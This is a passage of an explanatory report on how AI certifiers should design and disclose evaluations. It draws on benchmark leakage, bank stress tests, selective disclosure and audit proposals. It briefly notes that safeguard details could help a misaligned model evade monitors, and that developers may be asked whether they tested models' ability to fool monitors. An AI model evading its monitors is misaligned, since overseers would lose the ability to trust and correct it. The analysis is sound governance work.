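| 3 | 80% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Published test | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

After ten tests, secrecy has lost most of its benefit. The leaked information does harm because the certifier's tests don't cover dangers in proportion to their importance. If they did, a developer who learned what the tests covered would prepare for each danger in the right proportion.

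Truong and colleagues give a general bound for an evaluator that draws *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds from a universe of |*F*| tasks. If the developer's beliefs start out equal to society's weights, the loss after *t* rounds is at most

4*B* · *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|).

With 1,000 tasks and ten rounds, using 5 tasks per round instead of 20 lowers the bound from about 0.67*B* to 0.19*B*. But a score based on 5 tasks has four times the variance. For a system that passes half of all tasks, the typical error is 11 percentage points with 20 tasks and 22 points with 5. Few certifiers would want to approve or refuse a system based on a score with an error that large.

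Since the loss cannot exceed *B*, the bound is uninformative once *kt* exceeds a third of |*F*|. At 20 tasks per round, this happens in round 17. With 2*B* in place of 4*B*, the bounds after ten rounds are 0.33*B* and 0.10*B*, and at 20 tasks per round the bound remains informative for 50 rounds.

The formula also assumes that the developer changes its mind slowly. Its proof treats the developer's starting beliefs as if they rested on |*F*| earlier observations, or 1,000 in this case. The theorem itself describes much weaker starting beliefs, for which the bound would become useless almost immediately. If the starting beliefs rested on only 50 observations, the 50 tasks observed over ten rounds would count for half of the developer's beliefs, and even the tighter bound would rule nothing out.

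### Changing the test

An evaluator can slow the damage by correcting gaps in its tests. Truong and colleagues suggest finding these gaps through incident reports, audits of what the tests cover, and checks on whether models rank differently on different subsets of tasks. Each round, the evaluator moves a share ρ of its testing towards a gap it has found, and the developer's older observations become out of date.

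Suppose again that the evaluator uses 20 of 1,000 tasks per round. Without corrections, past tests make up 17% of the developer's beliefs after ten rounds and 67% after a hundred. If the evaluator shifts a tenth of its testing each round, that share levels off at *k*/(ρ|*F*| + *k*), or 17%.

Truong and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question draws on each of eight underlying skills. The simulated game used 400 tasks, of which the evaluator knew only the 90 that draw on four of the skills. The developer had a limited amount of ability to divide among all eight skills.

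The developer trained only for the four skills, however many tasks the evaluator published. When the evaluator instead drew a single secret task, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best outcome for society. Developers that knew of fewer skills did worse.

Truong and colleagues then ran the game for 200 rounds. Without corrections, society's loss kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With corrections of 10% or 20% per round, the loss rose at first and then fell. The total loss varied about ninetyfold between the best and worst contours on their map of strategies. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and rarely change them, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

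In these runs, losses were far below the guaranteed limits. With 32 tasks per round and corrections of 10%, the theoretical limit on long-run loss was about 0.4, but the simulated loss stayed below about 0.006. A bound of 0.67*B* is therefore a poor forecast of the loss a leak would cause. The simulated developer also behaves exactly as the theory assumes, so the experiment checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about real companies.

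There is also a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which weighs noise in the score against leakage. It gives about five tasks when there are 1,000 in all, the evaluator corrects 10% per round and a system passes half of them. In the simulation, the formula was only a rough guide. It gave about 10 tasks when 3 were best, and 12 when 34 were best, though in the second case a wide range of choices did almost equally well. It also gives a unit of variance the same weight as a unit of lost performance, and a certifier that fears wrongly approving a dangerous system might weigh them quite differently.

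Real evaluators may not be able to make corrections this quickly. HELM, a collection of benchmarks for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. Others are faster; LiveBench, for example, replaces tasks monthly. Truong and colleagues did not measure how quickly real evaluators find and fill gaps, and leave this to future work. Until someone measures it, nobody can use their model to predict how long a particular private benchmark will last.

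### Scores leak too

A certifier could keep the questions hidden even after the test and release only the score. This is difficult if the system runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can then read every question. Even if the questions stay hidden, the developer can learn something about the answers from the scores.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A team submits 500 sets of random answers and sees the score for each. It reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, then answers each question by a majority vote of all 500 sets. The team can expect to score about 71%, although it knows nothing about the subject and has never seen a question. This works because each score reveals a little about the correct answers, and the vote combines this information.

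In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, an early disclosure rule for tests, as a defence for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly. The Ladder reports a team's new score, rounded, only if it beats the team's best so far by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old best.

If the team's best score is 50% and the step is 7 percentage points, the chance that any of the 500 coin-toss sets produces a new score is about 0.2%, so the team almost certainly learns nothing it could combine. Blum and Hardt proved that the best reported score stays close to the true one even if teams choose each submission based on earlier results, and that the possible error grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

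The drawback of this rule is that a team that really improves by five points sees no change. That may be acceptable for a certifier, which mainly needs to decide on approval, not help developers make small improvements. A bare "pass" or "fail" reveals even less, although a developer that can apply repeatedly with slightly different versions could still work out roughly where the pass mark is.

The Ladder protects the answers to a fixed set of questions. It doesn't stop a developer from learning what kinds of task the certifier uses and training for those, which is the problem Truong and colleagues study. A certifier with both problems would need to limit what it reports and keep changing what it tests.

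### Secret models in bank stress tests

Bank regulators have argued about secret tests for years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses an annual stress test to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed gave only a broad description of the models behind these estimates until 2018. In 2019 it began to reveal more about certain equations and variables and to show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but it kept part of the models secret.

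*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) examines whether secrecy helps. In the paper's model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It always prefers the risky asset and knows how that asset would do in a crisis. The regulator has only an imperfect estimate of this, and fails a bank that chose the risky asset if the estimate is too low. A bank that knows the regulator's model can work out the estimate in advance.

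Suppose the bank gains 1 from a risky asset that passes and loses 1 from one that fails. Sound assets pass 80% of the time and unsound ones 30%. If the bank knows the model, it buys whatever will pass, including 30% of unsound assets. If the model is secret, an unsound asset is worth 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, to the bank on average, so the bank doesn't buy it. A sound asset is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, so the bank does.

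Secrecy can also deter banks from buying sound assets. If failing costs 5, even a sound asset is worth 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, so the bank buys only the safe asset. The regulator can solve this by making the test easier. If sound assets pass 95% of the time and unsound ones 60%, a sound asset is worth 0.7 to the bank and an unsound one −1.4, so the bank buys only sound assets. The same easy test would let through 60% of unsound assets if the bank knew the model.

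Leitner and Williams prove that, under their assumptions, a regulator that can set the pass mark freely always does better by keeping its model secret than by revealing it. The analogous danger in AI is that a developer with several versions of a system submits the one that the test happens to overrate, which it can do only if it can predict the results.

Secrecy deters developers from submitting unsafe systems only if failing hurts them. If a developer can try again after a failure, it has no reason to hold back an unsafe system, and a secret test may work no better than a published one. The harm from failing must also be similar for everyone. Suppose a regulator tests banks' assets with a secret model, and failing matters little to half the banks and a great deal to the other half. The first half buy every risky asset, and the same assets pass as would if the banks knew the model. The second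 half buy none. Secrecy therefore stops unsound assets only in the second half, and it keeps out all of that half's sound ones too, which is a loss if the assets that pass are good for society on balance. Leitner and Williams show that revealing the model can be better when banks differ this much and the regulator must use one pass mark for all of them. AI developers may differ just as much, since a failed evaluation could ruin a start-up but be a minor setback for a large company.

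The regulator sometimes does best by revealing part of the result in advance. Suppose its model rates assets high, middle or low, and assets rated high or middle pass. Sound assets receive these three ratings 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, and unsound assets 10%, 40% and 50%. The bank loses 0.9 if an asset fails. Under full secrecy, an unsound asset has an expected value to the bank of 0.5 − 0.45, or 0.05, so the bank buys it, and half of unsound assets pass.

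Now the regulator tells the bank in advance whenever the rating is high, and otherwise says nothing. If the bank hears nothing, an unsound asset's chance of passing is only four in nine and its average value falls to −0.06, so the bank avoids it. Only the 10% of unsound assets that the model rates high pass, while 90% of sound assets still pass. Raising the pass mark to "high" would stop as many unsound assets, but would also fail half of the sound ones. In the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023) find that partial disclosure can be best when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do little damage.

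The regulator has to keep its promise to announce high ratings, even though once it sees one, it would rather say nothing so that the bank stays careful.

Partial disclosure can also expose many firms to the same risks. Leitner and Williams warn that if the regulator shows how its models treat particular loan portfolios, many banks may move towards those portfolios and become vulnerable to the same shocks. Similarly, if an AI certifier released sample questions, every developer might prepare for the same few dangers and neglect the rest.

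### Why the Federal Reserve opened its models

In 2016, Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that fully disclosing its stress-test models would let banks take risks that the models miss. Banks complained that even with careful preparation, they could unexpectedly fail the tests, which would be costly. According to Hintze (2026), a 2024 lawsuit over the opaque models and their volatile results spurred the Federal Reserve to propose changes.

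In November 2025, the Federal Reserve invited public comment on its stress-test models in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) said it would keep banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. On September 30, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized its changes by a 6–1 vote (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now ask for comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years.

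The averaging starts in 2028, according to 鲍's report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their overall level much. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against them, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

It is too early to know whether Barr is right. The decision suggests that a regulator may find it hard to keep a test secret when the companies it tests have money and lawyers, and AI certifiers would face such companies too. The decision doesn't show that gaming was never a serious threat, because banks also wanted predictable requirements and a chance to object to errors.

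### When developers guess the rule

Secrecy might only make applicants guess at the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, which uses a secret formula to score Germans' creditworthiness. A crowdsourced project collected data from the public to reconstruct the formula. Applicants who learn a rule this way will still try to game it, but they will know it only imperfectly.

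Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the increase in a decision-maker's errors when applicants have to guess the rule instead of knowing it. They show that a small mistake in the guess can have large consequences, because applicants who game a rule tend to end up just past where they think the pass mark is.

The earlier example from Perez-Richet and Skreta shows how this can happen. True scores are spread evenly from −3 to 2, and systems above 0 are safe. Developers can profitably fake up to one extra point, so if they know the pass mark is 1, every safe system passes and no unsafe one does.

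Now suppose the mark is 1 but is kept secret, and developers believe it is 0.95. Only 1% of systems score between the two marks, but the error keeps half of all safe systems off the market. Developers of safe systems below 0.95 raise their scores to exactly 0.95, and all of those systems fail. Safe systems between 0.95 and 1 also fail, because their developers see no need to raise the scores. If developers had guessed 1.05 instead, only the safe systems below 0.05 would have failed, so cautious developers would aim too high and waste some effort.

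The price of opacity can also be negative. If the certifier had naively set the mark at 0, developers who knew this would have faked their way up to it from as low as −1. If they had wrongly believed the mark was −0.05, all of these unsafe systems would have failed and every safe one would still have passed. A wrong guess by developers helps when it cancels out a mistake by the certifier, but the certifier can't count on that.

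Secrecy can also do disproportionate harm to people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from, as Ghalme and colleagues find in experiments with data on loan requests. Similarly, a company that has submitted many systems to an AI certifier would know more about the certifier's habits than a newcomer, even if the newcomer's system is safer.

### Who checks a secret test

A developer whose system fails a secret test may not know what to fix. If the test is wrong, for instance by counting a harmless answer as dangerous, the developer may be unable to show it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can be harder to audit and less accountable to the public. Classified benchmarks, like those of the National Security Agency, probably leak less than others, but outsiders are even less likely to find mistakes in them.

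The people who run the test may also have their own reasons for keeping it secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that people who make decisions with algorithms are supposed to act for the public but often have other interests, and can cite the risk of gaming to hide bias or careless work. An AI certifier could do the same to hide that its test is out of date or that it is more lenient with some developers.

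Cofone and Strandburg therefore want a decision-maker's duty to disclose to depend on the quality of its decisions. It can publish its error rates first, since applicants learn little from them about how to game the rule. If the errors are mostly wrongful approvals or mostly wrongful refusals, or affect some groups much more than others, the decision-maker should have to explain why or reveal more. An AI certifier could publish how often systems it approved later proved unsafe, and have independent experts re-examine a sample of those it refused.

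They also point out that a certifier can give different information to different audiences at different times. It could let outside auditors see the current questions, tell a developer which area its system failed in, and publish questions it no longer uses. Each of these disclosures reveals something about the test, as the leakage results show, so the certifier would also have to write new questions regularly.

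How much a certifier needs to hide depends on how good its test is. If the only way to raise a score is to make the system safer, publishing the test does no harm and tells developers what to improve. Leitner and Williams find something similar for banks when the pass mark is fixed. In some of their examples, secrecy is better when the regulator's model is moderately accurate, but revealing the model is better when it is very accurate, because the regulator then has less need of what the bank knows. (Revealing is also better in these examples when the model is very inaccurate.)

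The same reasoning applies to the list of areas a test covers. Hiding the list can make developers prepare for dangers that the certifier has missed. A certifier confident that it had missed nothing important could publish the list and the weight of each area, and keep only the questions secret. For now, certifiers can hardly be that confident about advanced AI, which is a reason to leave some areas unannounced. But developers can be expected to prepare for an unannounced danger only if they already know about it.

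## Should developers choose which results the certifier sees?

Developers test their own systems long before a certifier does, and they know which results look good. The certifier could let each developer decide which results to hand over. According to an argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981, this doesn't harm the certifier, because developers will end up showing all their results.

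### Why silence can give a developer away

Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the certifier allows wider deployment for developers it believes scored higher. If nobody showed a score, the certifier would assume the average of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by showing its result. The certifier would then infer that any developer that stayed silent had scored between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. Now the developers above 25 would gain by showing theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain.

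The argument needs all of these premises:

- Every developer has a result, and the certifier knows this.
- The certifier can verify any result that a developer shows.
- Showing a result costs the developer nothing.
- A higher score always benefits the developer.
- The certifier treats silence as bad news.

Unravelling can fail if a developer doesn't know what its audience wants, as *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses. For instance, a high score in biology knowledge might please customers but alarm a certifier.

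Voluntary disclosure can also fail if the certifier only approves or refuses. A certifier that thinks the average system is safe enough will approve developers who show no results, so nobody has a reason to show any. The certifier can fix this by announcing that it will refuse every application without a result. Developers with passing scores will then show them, and a separate duty to disclose would add nothing.

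### When the certifier doesn't know which tests exist

The hardest premise to defend is that the certifier knows every developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast at all, so a silent manager may simply have nothing to disclose. As *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains, sellers with bad enough news can then stay silent and look the same as sellers who have none.

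In the example, let *u* be the share of developers who never ran the test. Those who did run it stay silent if they scored below some cutoff *t*. At the cutoff, a developer's true score equals the score that the certifier assumes for a silent developer, which works out to

*t* = 100√*u* / (1 + √*u*).

If half of developers have no result, the others stay silent if they scored below 41. The cutoff falls to 24 if one in ten has no result, and to 9 if only one in a hundred has none. So even when the certifier has only a little doubt about whether a silent developer has a result, quite a few bad results can stay hidden. Developers who really have no result lose out, because the certifier treats them as if they had scored at the cutoff, when they would average 50.

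In AI evaluations, the certifier doesn't know how many settings a developer tried, so its doubt extends beyond a single test. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a sender in the developer's position, who can prove each result but can't prove that there are no others.

### The best of many tries

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows one furnace model with a lower lifetime cost. A buyer may be able to check the chart, but not how many other charts the salesman could have drawn.

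A developer that chooses which test scores to submit can make its system look better than it is. Suppose it trains 10 versions of a system, all equally good, tests each one once and submits the best score. If the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed, the best of 10 scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true level, and the best of 25 is about 1.97 above it.

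Suppose the true level is 80%, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (about right for a test of 400 questions), and the pass mark is 83%.

| Versions tried | Average best score | Chance of reaching 83% | Pass mark that would keep the chance at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 7% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 19% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 50% | 84.9% |
| 25 | 83.9% | 82% | 85.5% |

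A certifier that knows how many versions a developer tested can cancel the advantage of extra tries by raising the pass mark. If it doesn't know, a mark strict enough for a developer that tested 25 versions is too strict for one that tested a single version.

Versions of the same system tend to make the same mistakes, so luck separates their scores less. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average gain from picking the highest scorer is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ten versions, that gain is 0.49 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.90 and 1.13 at 0.46. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found both correlations in the same family of models. The 0.90 came from pooling all the questions, most of which were from one large benchmark. The 0.46 was for the overall score, which gives a large and a small benchmark equal weight,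 so most of its noise comes from the small one. If a developer chooses by overall score, the relevant correlation is 0.46.

Yang and Chen also calculate how many versions a developer could have hidden before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 leads over the next model were too small to be convincing even if no versions had been hidden. One of the other three would stop being convincing if the developer had tried just three versions.

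Picking the version with the best score also tends to pick a better system when the versions differ in quality. If their true levels vary as much as the noise does, the highest of ten scores is 4.4 points above the average, and half of that lead comes from a higher true level.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined private testing on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site, now called Arena, uses the votes to score each model. Singh and colleagues gathered records of two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. In a sample from early 2025, they found 27 private variants that Meta had tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten, and academic labs none.

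Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. In an experiment, they entered one Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied, correctly, that the gap between the identical models was within the margin of error, about 20 points either way. But a developer that picks the best of several scores benefits from that error. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then gain about 22 points by luck, assuming independent errors. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

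Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their figures conflict. A summary in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objects that the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. The simulation shows that testing more variants raises the best score, but it is poor evidence of how much any developer gained.

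Arena also argues that the bias disappears as visitors cast fresh votes after the release. This is true in the long run, but if 3,000 earlier votes still count towards the score, adding 2,000 fresh ones leaves 60% of the bias.

Private testing also gives developers data they can use to fit their models to the leaderboard. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so the gain on the live site could differ.

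The model Meta listed also differed from the one it released. The site's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. The site has done neither, but it has changed other rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than ten variants in parallel, which stayed until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Under the current policy (Arena, 2026), every model that the site tested anonymously before release starts with a preliminary score. A developer that launches a model early on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the same model elsewhere. Developers may still test several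 variants in private and withdraw the ones they don't like.

### Four ways to limit the choice

A certifier could require developers to register each test before they run it. Some drug companies have pledged to do this for clinical trials, after accusations that companies had withheld results. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) describes one case, in which critics said GlaxoSmithKline had withheld data that suggested a link between its antidepressant Paxil and suicidal behaviour in teenagers. With a register, the certifier knows which results should exist, so it can again treat a missing result as a bad sign. However, drug trials are hard to run in secret because they need patients and doctors, whereas an AI developer can test 25 versions on its own computers overnight and then register a test of the best one.

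Requiring developers to report every run would give the certifier more information. The certifier could average ten scores, which would reduce the noise in the example from 2 points to 0.6. But the certifier would have to define what counts as a run, since developers test a system many times during training. It would also need some way to check that developers had reported every run.

Limiting submissions is easier to enforce. With three tries, luck adds only 1.7 points on average. But the limit helps little if the developer has a good private imitation of the test and can use it to choose what to submit.

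The certifier could also run the test itself, on new questions. The best scorer of ten equally good versions, which averaged 83.1% in the developer's tests, would then average 80%. The certifier wouldn't need to know how many versions the developer had tried. Running the test would also let the certifier decide how detailed the result is. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) finds that a sender who designs the test and can hide its result will choose a pass/fail test if testing often produces no evidence.

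A fresh test by the certifier is the best of the four for anything the certifier can test, because it works even if the developer conceals every earlier run. It doesn't undo fitting, and it can't replace evidence that only the developer has, such as records of how a system behaved during months of use inside the company.

### When the best result is more informative

A certifier can sometimes learn more from a single result the developer chose than from one picked at random, even if the developer hides the rest. Candidates in France's *agrégation*, an examination for teaching posts, draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows when an examiner learns more from a question the candidate chose than from one picked at random.

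Suppose safe systems have a true level of 84%, unsafe ones have a true level of 80%, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 2 points. The certifier knows how many versions each developer tried and sets its pass mark so that 7% of unsafe systems pass.

| What the certifier sees | Safe systems that fail, normal noise | Safe systems that fail, exponential noise |
|---|---|---|
| One random score | 31% | 51% |
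| The best of ten scores | 2% | 59% |

With normal noise, the best of ten scores is higher than a typical score but varies less from one developer to the next, so once the certifier raises the pass mark to allow for the selection, passing depends less on luck. Exponential noise occasionally produces a score that is far too high, and choosing the best of ten tends to pick out those scores. In general, selection helps if very large errors in the developer's favour are rare enough.

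If reading the scores took no time, seeing all ten would be at least as good in either case. When each result takes the certifier time to check, Di Tillio and colleagues find that it may do better to accept only one. If the developer can easily run more tests and the noise is, for example, normal, it will run a great many to find an impressive result, and the certifier can infer a lot from the one it reports.

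This requires the certifier to allow correctly for the selection, and people often don't. In a laboratory experiment in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024), some recipients partly ignored the fact that the sender had selected the evidence. In another experiment, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, researchers selected their samples much as the theory predicts, but evaluators departed from it significantly. In the earlier example, a certifier that kept the pass mark at 83% would approve half of the unsafe systems instead of 7%.

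### When a register discourages testing

Companies may respond to a register by running fewer tests. Herresthal studies a regulator that must decide whether to leave a product on the market. The company also wants to withdraw the product if it is dangerous enough, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, but it is less cautious than the regulator.

Suppose 80 of 100 products are safe. The regulator wants to keep a product on the market only if it is at least 75% likely to be safe, while the company would accept 30%. The company can run one more test, which proves 60% of the safe products safe and 30% of the unsafe ones unsafe, and is inconclusive for the rest. After an inconclusive test, a product is about 70% likely to be safe, so the regulator would withdraw it but the company would rather keep it.

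If the regulator sees every test, the company won't run this one, because the result is inconclusive 46% of the time and an inconclusive result would take the product off the market. All 20 unsafe products then stay on the market. If the company can test in private, it runs the test, reports the six products that turn out to be unsafe and says nothing about the rest. The regulator can work out that each of the rest is 85% likely to be safe, so it lets them stay on the market. Both the company and the regulator are better off than when the regulator sees every test.

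The company must also withhold results that prove a product safe. Otherwise the regulator would know that silence meant an inconclusive result. If the regulator withdraws every product that has not been shown to be safe, private testing loses its advantage.

A more cautious company, which wants at least a 65% chance that a product is safe, would run the test even if the regulator could see the result. The register then helps the regulator, because the company can no longer hide inconclusive results. Registers therefore work best when the company is almost as cautious as the regulator, and can backfire when it is much less cautious.

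Herresthal also considers a compromise in which the regulator sees the findings only some of the time. In the example, the less cautious company still runs the test if the chance that the regulator will see the findings is below about 10%.

The argument for private testing depends on the developer wanting to know about serious dangers and on the certifier being willing to keep the product on the market if it hears nothing more. A developer that wants approval whatever the risk would never volunteer an unsafe result, and Herresthal finds that each side then does equally well under private and open testing. A developer that the certifier would otherwise refuse has little to lose from an open test, although Herresthal shows that private testing can still help in some such cases if evidence builds up gradually. A register is therefore less likely to discourage testing before approval than afterwards,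 when a bad result could take a product off the market.

### Asking developers what to measure

A developer may also know of a useful measure that the certifier doesn't. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) study when an agent (a company or worker) would tell an evaluator about such a measure. In their model, the evaluator pays the agent to do a job without knowing the agent's cost. A measure related to this cost lets the evaluator adjust the payment.

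Suppose a job costs the agent 20, 40, 90 or 110, with equal chances, and is worth 135 to the evaluator. Without a measure, the evaluator does best to offer 40. The agent accepts the two cheaper jobs and makes a profit of 20 on the cheapest, which averages 5 over all four. If a measure identifies the two costlier jobs, the evaluator offers 110 for those, and the agent's average profit rises to 10. If a measure identifies only the cheapest job, the evaluator offers 20 for it, and the agent makes no profit.

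Agents therefore want to reveal measures that identify the hardest jobs and conceal those that identify the easiest. Wang and colleagues give the example of a university that tells a government funder how many low-income students it enrols, but not how much it expects in private donations.

An agent may like a noisy measure even better than an accurate one. Suppose the measure that separates the two harder jobs from the two easier ones is wrong one time in ten. The evaluator still offers 110 for jobs labelled hard, and some easy jobs now get that price by mistake. The agent's average profit rises from 10 to 13. The evaluator's falls from 60 to about 55, but it would have been only 47.5 with no measure. Allowing some noise can thus lead an agent to reveal a measure it would otherwise conceal.

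These results carry over only loosely, because a certifier without payments can't offer more for harder jobs. Developers might volunteer measures that justify lenient treatment, and might agree to share rounded or aggregated figures where they would refuse to share exact ones. The model also assumes that an agent who reveals a measure must report its true value every time. A certifier could imitate this by asking developers to propose measures before they have any results, and then requiring them to report the results whatever they are.

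### Tests that developers pay for

In Chopra and Ely (2025), *Incentive-Compatible Information Design*, a company sells admissions tests to students, who know their chances of having high ability but not whether they have it. A college admits a student if the test result makes high ability likely enough. The company designs the tests and sets the fees to earn as much as possible.

Suppose the college wants high ability in at least 60% of the students it admits. Half of the students have a 70% chance of high ability, and the other half have a 40% chance. The company can sell the stronger students a test that only those with high ability pass, and the weaker students a test that everyone passes. Out of 100 students, 85 then pass, and 55 of these, or about 65%, have high ability. If the college sees only "pass" or "fail", it will admit everyone who passes.

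The fees lead different students to choose different tests. If admission is worth 1, the company can charge 1 for the easy test and 0.7 for the hard one, and no student gains by switching. Without fees, everyone would choose the easy test. A certifier that can't charge fees must attach some other drawback to the easy option, such as the narrow permit in the earlier menu. The example also shows the danger of letting developers pay for their own evaluations, because the testing company earns most from the applicants with the worse prospects. Chopra and Ely find that this happens for some distributions of students' chances, while for others the company is somewhat lenient with the strongest students instead.

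### What developers could show, and to whom

Many AI systems do sensitive work inside a company before, or without, any public release. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions about the models that developers use for such work, including AI research and producing training data. The questions cover four areas:

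- **Capabilities:** how the models score on relevant benchmarks, and what share of the company's computing for running models goes to them.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, and how long they work without human direction.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** who has access, and which uses the company prohibits.

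A standard list of questions makes silence easier to interpret, because everyone knows which answer is missing. Some of the proposed questions also give developers little room to choose what they report. The share of computing is an average over the month before publication, so a developer can't pick a flattering day. But another item, scores on "a few public benchmarks you consider especially relevant", lets the developer choose the benchmarks. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, and a certifier could make specific benchmarks like these compulsory.

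Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some answers from the public. Figures on computing could reveal a company's research strategy, and news of a large shift towards internal use might push competitors to speed up. Details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model evade them.

These costs weaken unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, covers a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which disclosure is costly. In the first example, where scores run from 0 to 100, suppose that showing a score harms the developer as much as losing 10 points. Developers with scores below 20 then stay silent. A developer with a score of 20 does equally well either way, because showing it leaves the developer with the equivalent of 10, which is the score the certifier assumes for silent developers. If the harm falls to 2 points, only developers with scores below 4 stay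 silent. Asking developers to show results to a certifier in confidence can therefore bring out more results than asking them to publish.

Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal for independent auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The auditors would interview staff and see non-public material such as model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power. They could view the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a shortened or redacted version.

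Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI in general. Their near-term goal for the most advanced companies is level 2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

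Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of just confirming results the developer had selected. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor, which is another way to pick the best of several results. Access to computing records could help auditors detect hidden runs, for example by showing whether a developer that reported three tests had used enough computing for thirty. But Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so for now even a thorough audit can't guarantee that a developer has shown every result.

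## How much should the certifier tell the public?

A certifier that has seen a developer's internal results must decide how much to publish. Certifiers in other industries often publish very little. A manufacturer that wants the Energy Star label must have a third party measure its product's energy use, but the label shows only that the product met the standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, looked at 174 voluntary eco-labels from OECD countries and found only five with exact or finely divided grades.

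Some certifiers withhold detail because it makes them more money. Others may withhold it to inform the public better, since the published grade affects who applies, how hard applicants work and what they gain by gaming.

### Coarse grades can attract more applicants

Harbaugh and Rasmusen study a certifier, such as a non-profit, that charges no fee and chooses the grading rule to make the public's estimate of each applicant's quality as accurate as possible. Applicants know their own quality. Applying is voluntary and takes time and effort.

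Suppose AI systems are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100. A developer's payoff is the public's estimate of its system's quality, minus 40 if the system is graded. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only developers with systems above 80 apply, just as only those above 20 showed their scores in the earlier example, where showing a score lowered the payoff by 10. The public estimates the quality of the ungraded systems at 40, their average.

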